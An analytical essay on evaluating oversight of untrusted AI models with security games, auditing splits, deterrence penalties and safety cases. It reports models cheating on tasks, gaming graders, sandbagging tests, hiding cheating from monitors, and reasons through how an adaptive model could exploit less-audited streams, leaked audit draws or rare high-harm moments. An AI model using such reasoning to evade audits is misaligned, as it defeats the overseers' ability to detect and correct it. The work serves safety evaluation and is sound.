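In the inspection games, a higher chance of inspection discouraged offenders. Here, an attack becomes more attractive as the agents grow more confident that they will be inspected, because they hope to interfere with the inspection. Auditing therefore deters such agents reliably only if they can't reach the auditor's records. An evaluation that openly skipped the check would also remove this reason to attack, but it would accept answers obtained by cheating.

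A company could not easily calculate the threshold in advance, because it depends on the risks agents perceive and on what they discover together. Graber's theory also takes those discoveries as given. A handful of agents made them, and the theory describes only the several hundred who responded.

### The case for treating failures as rates

Many failures of current models look like errors that occur at a rate. The security company Gray Swan tracks how often 20 models cheat on everyday tasks. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, an article on a French technology site, reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company could use these rates to choose between the two models without game theory, expecting about 80 cases of cheating from the first and more than 6,000 from the second in 10,000 similar tasks.

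Ordinary engineering also changes these rates. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, although results on a test of visible cheating would also improve if models became better at hiding it.

Evidence of a lasting hostile aim in deployed models is much weaker than evidence of cheating. OpenAI found no sign of a malicious persona in the versions of o3 that it studied, even when they misbehaved. It confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns. The models showed no awareness of being in deployment in any of those cases. Both percentages are minimums because they include only metagaming that the models wrote down.

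Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued for safety partly on two main claims, that the model it assessed lacked consistent dangerous goals and that it had only weak abilities to deceive on complex tasks. Developers have to establish the second claim again for each more capable model.

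A fixed rate can be a reasonable forecast for a given version of a model if the model's weights don't change, it learns nothing about the audits, and it can't see how other agents' work turned out. The agent that ran past the coin would meet all three conditions, but a coding agent with access to a shared record would not, even if it had no wish to harm anyone.

The forecast may also no longer hold once the developer trains the next version. OpenAI points out that developers turn the misbehavior they catch in deployment into new tests and then work to improve the scores. Models that misbehave only where nobody is looking could do well under this process. A company might see a stable failure rate for months with one version, then face a different pattern of failures after an update, with fewer in the places it had been auditing.

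The adaptation that researchers have measured also suggests aims different from the worst-case attacker's. The late version of o3 sought the grader's approval, and Vaid's agents tried to get their code to pass. In the two-stream example, a model with such aims would favor the less audited stream but would have no particular tendency to act where the harm is greatest. A nearly even split of the auditing would then beat the cautious split, but a company could rely on it only if it were sure of the model's aims.

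## Evaluating oversight of an untrusted model

If a model may adapt, a company can't use a count of past failures to estimate how much harm would get past its safeguards. It has to describe the situation as a game and work out how the model could play it. The two-stream auditing example is small enough to work through by hand. As before, an undetected bad act does 10 units of harm in stream A and 4 in stream B, and the company has enough auditing capacity to inspect one stream full-time.

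### Setting up the game

Evaluators should first write down the defender's whole strategy, including the probability of every check. For example, the strategy might be to inspect A with probability 5/7 and B otherwise. An inspection of A on the day of the test is only one draw from that strategy. The strategy also includes what the company plans to do later, such as halving its audits after six quiet months, because a patient model could wait for that change and exploit it.

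The evaluation also has to specify what the model can know. If the model knows only the odds, the cautious split (5/7 and 2/7) holds the expected loss at 2.86 per bad act. If it can see each draw, it always acts in the uninspected stream, and the loss doubles to 5.71. If it sees a fraction f of the draws, the loss is 2.86 × (1 + f), so a leak that reveals one draw in ten adds about 0.29.

What the model can alter also matters, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Graber endorses the advice, from a study of research agents, to keep the measurements out of the agent's reach and recompute its results independently.

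The opponent in the test must be free to choose whether, where and when to act. Suppose that one task in a hundred in stream A is a major software release, where a bad act does 200 units of harm instead of 10. The average harm in A rises only to 11.9, but a model that waits for a release causes an expected loss of 57 under the cautious split. A short test that contains no release would not reveal this risk. The company could treat releases as a separate stream and audit all of them, which would take little of the auditor's time.

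A misaligned model has difficulty choosing how often to misbehave when its copies cannot coordinate. Suppose a company spot-checks 20% of 100 tasks, each handled by a separate copy of the model. If each copy misbehaves with a probability of 2%, there is about a 54% chance that at least one does so and none are caught. That chance falls to about 14% if the probability is 0.2%, and to about 13% if it is 10%. A single model that could coordinate all its actions would misbehave once and escape detection 80% of the time.

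Anthropic (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 on this skill for its pilot sabotage risk report. The model did extremely poorly when monitoring was intermittent, as it would be in real use. It was somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored tasks were obviously different, as in the two-stream example when nobody audits A.

Finally, evaluators need to search for the opponent's best response to the particular defense they are testing. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, show how much this can matter for image classifiers. They tested attacks that make tiny changes to a picture so that a classifier mislabels it. The attacker prepares the changes on a substitute model and hopes they also fool the real one. Earlier tests had always used ordinary substitutes, even when the real model had been trained to resist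 such attacks. On one standard set of images, the best of these attacks added 4.6 percentage points to the error rate of the resistant models. When the attacker could also use a resistant substitute, the best attack added 17.2 points.

### Reporting more than one opponent

When an evaluation reports a single expected loss, readers can't see what it assumed about the opponent. The table shows the loss per bad act for three audit plans against six opponents. The middle four opponents are attackers whose payoff is the harm they cause, and quantal response describes how reliably each one picks the more harmful stream.

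| Opponent | Audit only B | Audit A just over half the time | Audit A 5/7 of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past rates (20% A, 80% B) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.86 |
| Random choice (λ = 0) | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.86 |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 2.86 |
| λ = 0.5 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 2.86 |
| Perfect choice | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.86 |
| Only wants to get something through | 10.0 | 2.0 | 2.86 |

Under the first plan, even an opponent that picked a stream by coin toss would cause a loss of 5.0, two and a half times the forecast of 2.0. The forecast relied on the model misbehaving mostly in B, so anything that changed that pattern, including an ordinary update to the model, would have made the forecast wrong.

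The last column is constant because, under the cautious split, the company loses the same amount through either stream. The worst case alone would not show that the middle plan is better against a model trying only to get something through. With the whole table, a decision-maker can weigh the rows by how likely each opponent seems and see which judgment matters most.

### Adding a penalty

So far the model has had to misbehave somewhere. Now suppose that it can refrain, which is worth 0 to it, and that being caught costs it p, measured in the same units as the harm. If c is the coverage of a stream where a bad act does h units of harm, the act is worth

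(1 − c) · h − c · p

to a model that values harm. The model refrains if this is zero or less, which requires coverage of at least h/(h + p). The company can deter bad acts in both streams if its one unit of auditing is enough for both requirements:

10/(10 + p) + 4/(4 + p) ≤ 1

This simplifies to p² ≥ 40, so the penalty must be at least √40, or about 6.3. At that penalty, the company should cover A 61% of the time and B 39%. The cautious split covers B too little, so deterring bad acts there would require a penalty of 10. If the auditor overlooks one bad act in five, the smallest sufficient penalty rises from 6.3 to about 9.7.

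Relying on the penalty is risky because, if the model doesn't mind being caught, the 61% plan allows it to cause a loss of 3.87 in stream A, compared with 2.86 under the cautious split. If the company thinks that p is either 0 or 7, the 61% plan is better when the chance that p is 7 exceeds about 26%.

The threshold also holds only if the model calculates perfectly. With a penalty of 7, a bad act is slightly worse than refraining, so a model with λ = 0.5 would still misbehave at 63% of its opportunities. With a penalty of 20, it would misbehave at about 8% of them. To deter a model that makes mistakes, a company therefore needs a wide margin above the threshold.

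### Harmless or deterred

A harmless model never misbehaves, and neither does a model that the audits deter perfectly. A record of zero observed attacks therefore can't distinguish them, however long it is.

Suppose a company is 90% sure that its model is harmless. It gives a 5% chance that the model is harmful but deterred by audits, and a 5% chance that the model misbehaves in one task in a hundred regardless of audits. The company audits half of the first 1,000 tasks and finds nothing wrong. The chance that the model misbehaves regardless of audits falls to about 0.03%, while the chance that it is harmful but deterred rises slightly, from 5% to 5.3%.

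The difference matters when the company uses the clean record to justify fewer audits. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly notes that when software monitors whether a system is operating within its safe limits, detecting no violations doesn't prove that the limits hold unless someone has separately shown that the monitor would detect a violation. Even a monitor that detects every violation can't show what the model would do without it.

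To learn that, a company would have to change what the model believes about the audits. It could openly reduce them in a setting where bad actions do no real damage, but a model that recognized the test might keep behaving well. Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model different beliefs about its grader, which suggests another approach. The company could use invented documents to teach one copy that audits are frequent and the other that they are rare. If the model is harmless, both copies should behave the same way.

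Estimating p is difficult because nobody knows what an AI model would lose if caught. A human offender may face a fine or prison. Anthropic says that a handful of clearly detected sabotage attempts could lead it to remove a model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. These responses are penalties only if the model has goals they would frustrate. A model with no goals beyond the current conversation would lose almost nothing, while one whose goals extended to later tasks or to other copies of itself might lose a great deal.

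The penalty could also change over time. If it is the loss of future opportunities, p shrinks as the model approaches retirement, and the same audits could suddenly stop deterring it. The model's estimate of its chance of being caught can change as well. Graber points out that agents who watched others attack for days without consequence would come to see less risk in attacking. The threat of detection therefore weakens unless the defender sometimes catches an attacker and the other agents find out.

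### Security games for AI oversight

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 use parts of this approach, but they often model a different attacker. Kim and colleagues suggest three uses for security games. In training, an auditor would decide which human feedback to recheck, since corrupting 1% to 5% of it can noticeably change a model's behavior. Before release, an organization would divide its reviewers among fields such as coding, where errors are common but often minor, and medicine, where they may be rarer but worse. During deployment, a company would decide which of several models to trust with each task.

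The attacker in the first case is a person who tampers with the data. In the other two, it may be someone exploiting a weak spot or a stand-in for uncertainty about where the model will fail. Kim and colleagues say security games have the advantage that they can focus on people and institutions instead of attributing agency to the model. This focus makes the proposal easier to accept for people who doubt that models have aims, but it leaves out most of what an evaluation of an untrusted model needs, such as what the model knows and whether it can wait.

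Treating ordinary failures as an attacker's choices also leads to a cautious split that loses more than the fixed-rate plan if the old failure rates persist. It would make sense to use the game where someone might adapt and failure rates everywhere else.

Kim and colleagues offer no experiments, and they acknowledge the difficulties. The tasks a language model might perform are nearly endless, unlike the terminals at an airport, and some of its failures appear only when several steps combine. Someone would have to estimate the harm in each case while the models, and therefore the payoffs, keep changing. They also acknowledge that security games assume a very strong adversary, and ask what guarantees would be possible under weaker assumptions.

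### Finding flaws and repairing them

Most companies don't have a fixed defense, because they repair weaknesses as they discover them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, describe this as a race between a defender and an attacker to find the same flaw. If the attacker wins, it profits until the defender repairs the damage. The attacker gives up searching when

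m · μ ≥ v · r / c_A

where m is the defender's rate of finding flaws, μ is its rate of repair after an attack, v is the attacker's gain per unit of time, r is how fast a unit of effort finds flaws, and c_A is the cost of that effort.

In their main example, the right-hand side is 4 and both of the defender's rates start at 1, which gives the attacker a 50% chance of success. Doubling both rates or quadrupling either one would deter the attacker.

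Full deterrence is not always the defender's best plan. Suppose each unit of discovery costs 1.5, each unit of repair costs 2, and a successful attack costs the defender 8 per unit of time. Spending nothing has an expected cost of 4.00, and full deterrence costs 3.43. Under the best plan, which costs 3.03 in total, the defender spends mostly on faster repair and the attacker succeeds a third of the time. Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration, not as estimates of real costs.

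The condition transfers poorly to an untrusted model inside a company. It assumes no penalty for being caught and deters an attacker only by making the search for weaknesses a waste of effort. A model that reads the company's code as part of its job might notice weaknesses with almost no extra effort. As c_A approaches zero, the right-hand side grows without limit, so no practical rate of discovery and repair is enough. The company would then need to deter the model with the risk of detection, which brings back the problem of p.

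Majumdar and Chavan also prove that testing eventually finds every flaw in a finite set if each remaining flaw has some minimum chance of discovery in every round and later updates don't undo earlier repairs. With 1,000 flaws and a 1% chance per round, about 990 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of finding them all. But a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test can reduce that chance to zero for the behavior that worries its developers. And if new capabilities keep adding flaws, the defender may eventually fix each one but still have at least one open at any time.

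### Publishing the defense

Some developers publish details of their safeguards. Outsiders need these details to check the safeguards, but attackers can use them too. Fenaux and colleagues tried to measure how much disclosure helps attackers by comparing defenders who reveal whether their image classifier is resistant to attack with defenders who keep this secret. The table gives the share of images that one attack caused the classifiers to mislabel.

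| Attacker practices on | Ordinary classifier | Resistant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary classifier | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| A resistant classifier | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If a defender announces a resistant classifier, the attacker practices on one, and 36.41% of the images are misclassified. If the defender secretly uses an ordinary classifier 21.5% of the time, the attacker can't be sure which kind it faces, and the error rate falls by 0.34 percentage points to 36.07%. Disclosure raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image set, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among all nine attacks, disclosure did not raise the error rate on one image set and raised it by 0.18 points on the other.

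These differences are small, and they arise because Fenaux and colleagues required the open defender to commit to one type of classifier. The game is zero-sum, so a defender could publish the odds of 21.5% and hide only which classifier is running, and the share would still be 36.07%. The study therefore measures how much a defender loses by revealing which classifier was drawn, or by refusing to randomize, and it gives no reason to hide the strategy.

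A company auditing an untrusted model could likewise publish how often it inspects each stream, which might help by deterring the model. Publishing exactly what the auditor looks for is riskier, because it could reveal kinds of bad acts the auditor would miss. An evaluation should measure how much protection would remain if those details leaked.

### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and AI developers have begun to use them. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) explains why Anthropic calls its report on Opus 4 a risk report rather than a safety case. In many other fields, the term "safety case" suggests rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI safety doesn't have.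 Even if it had such statistics, they would be a poor guide to a model that adapts.

The company had originally hoped to make three independent arguments: that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe, wouldn't try to, and would be stopped if it tried. Bowman says none of them was strong enough alone. Current models can already do frightening things if they aren't monitored. Tests can't rule out rare lapses in which a model behaves out of character. No leading developer has all the monitoring it would need.

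Anthropic instead analyzed nine ways in which sabotage could lead to disaster, and concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It rated monitoring as strong protection against a model copying itself out of the company's systems, moderate protection against five of the other routes, and weak protection against the remaining three. An adaptive model would prefer those three, which include leaking company secrets and deliberately doing poor safety research. A game-based evaluation would measure how much harm the model could do by choosing whichever of the nine best served its purposes. Anthropic argues mainly that Opus 4 lacked the skill and the settled goals to make such a choice, and gives no numerical estimate of the risk.

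It did check directly for one kind of adaptation, which was whether training had taught the model to hide its cheating, as happened in Google's accidental run. If it had, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning and comments should have raised fewer alarms over time than one that read everything. The two monitors' alarm rates rose and fell together, which suggests that the model was not learning to hide.

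Anthropic also argues that hidden bad goals would probably have surfaced as surprising behavior after release. In a footnote, it concedes an exception for a model that has such goals but doesn't think it has yet been in a situation where acting on them makes sense. A clean record can't rule out such a patient or deterred model. Anthropic considers this possibility implausible for Opus 4 because it would require very strong awareness and complex reasoning. That was probably right for a model that often failed at tasks longer than tens of minutes, but the argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

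The evaluation organization METR reviewed Anthropic's report with access to the unpublished parts. Anthropic had argued that pretending to be less capable would serve few purposes, since a weak model gets less access. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR counters that hiding its abilities could help a model waiting for a better opportunity. METR also doubts that a model would need to write down simple reasoning about bad goals, which makes monitoring its reasoning less reassuring. METR still agrees that the risk from Opus 4 was very low.

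Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 separately claims that the model is unable to undermine its own alignment assessment, so readers can at least see how much depends on that claim. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, it raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't scheme, meaning pursue its own aims covertly. Such an argument tries to show that the model can't adapt. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, object that the evidence consists of the model's poor test results, and that nothing proves it wasn't failing on purpose. They consider the results moderate evidence about the tasks tested and only weak evidence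 about real use. The argument is somewhat circular, because a low score shows inability only if the model was trying, and a model able to scheme might not try.

Barrett and colleagues also dispute that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, although nobody had hidden anything. A model that could make one such change might not care about being caught afterwards, in which case a penalty would not deter it. They criticize the safety case, too, for not specifying how human oversight works in practice. Without those details, nobody can calculate a best response to the oversight.

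Another criticism is that AI safety cases depend too much on tests just before release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. They want AI developers to track hazards from early training until a model's retirement. This would help with adaptation, because a company could notice when training starts to reward concealment instead of trying to detect the result later.

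But safety engineering also has a gap, because its methods don't account for a threat that adapts to the defenses. Testing whether an engine survives a bird strike works because birds don't change their behavior to exploit the engine's weaknesses. Feakins and colleagues note that safety and security have traditionally been separate fields, and give this as a reason for care in combining them. A misaligned model is a concern for both fields. If developers borrow only safety methods, they risk repeating the mistake DHS made when it applied reactor analysis to terrorism.

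### The cost of assuming the worst

Worst-case analysis may seem to take too much work and to be too pessimistic. Anthropic's first report took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took four person-months, even without much access to the company. Most measured failures of current models look more like ordinary errors than plots, and a company whose auditors spend their time on imaginary attackers will miss real mistakes. A pessimist can also use any chance of catastrophe to justify almost unlimited spending.

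British safety regulation limits that spending. Operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", so they can stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest applying this principle to AI, where the severity of a possible catastrophe could otherwise seem infinite. Applying it still requires estimating the benefit, which depends on how the model would respond. In the auditing example, increasing the company's auditing by a tenth reduces the loss per bad act by 0.20 at the old fixed rates, and by 0.29 if the model adapts and the company keeps that loss equal across both streams.

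The larger gain in the example requires no extra auditing, because it comes from moving the existing auditor from B alone to the cautious split. A company that keeps the fixed-rate plan because it estimates the chance of adaptation is below the 11% threshold should say so, and should have a better reason for that estimate than a clean record.

Evaluators can also limit the opponent to what a model could plausibly do. This is less pessimistic than assuming perfect knowledge and calculation, but it depends on measuring the model's abilities well. Anthropic had little confidence that its sabotage tests had drawn out Opus 4's best performance, so a sensible limit would include opponents somewhat stronger than the tests suggest.

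Detailed searches can be limited to the few streams where a rough calculation shows that the worst case is large, just as a low-harm third stream needed no audits in the example.
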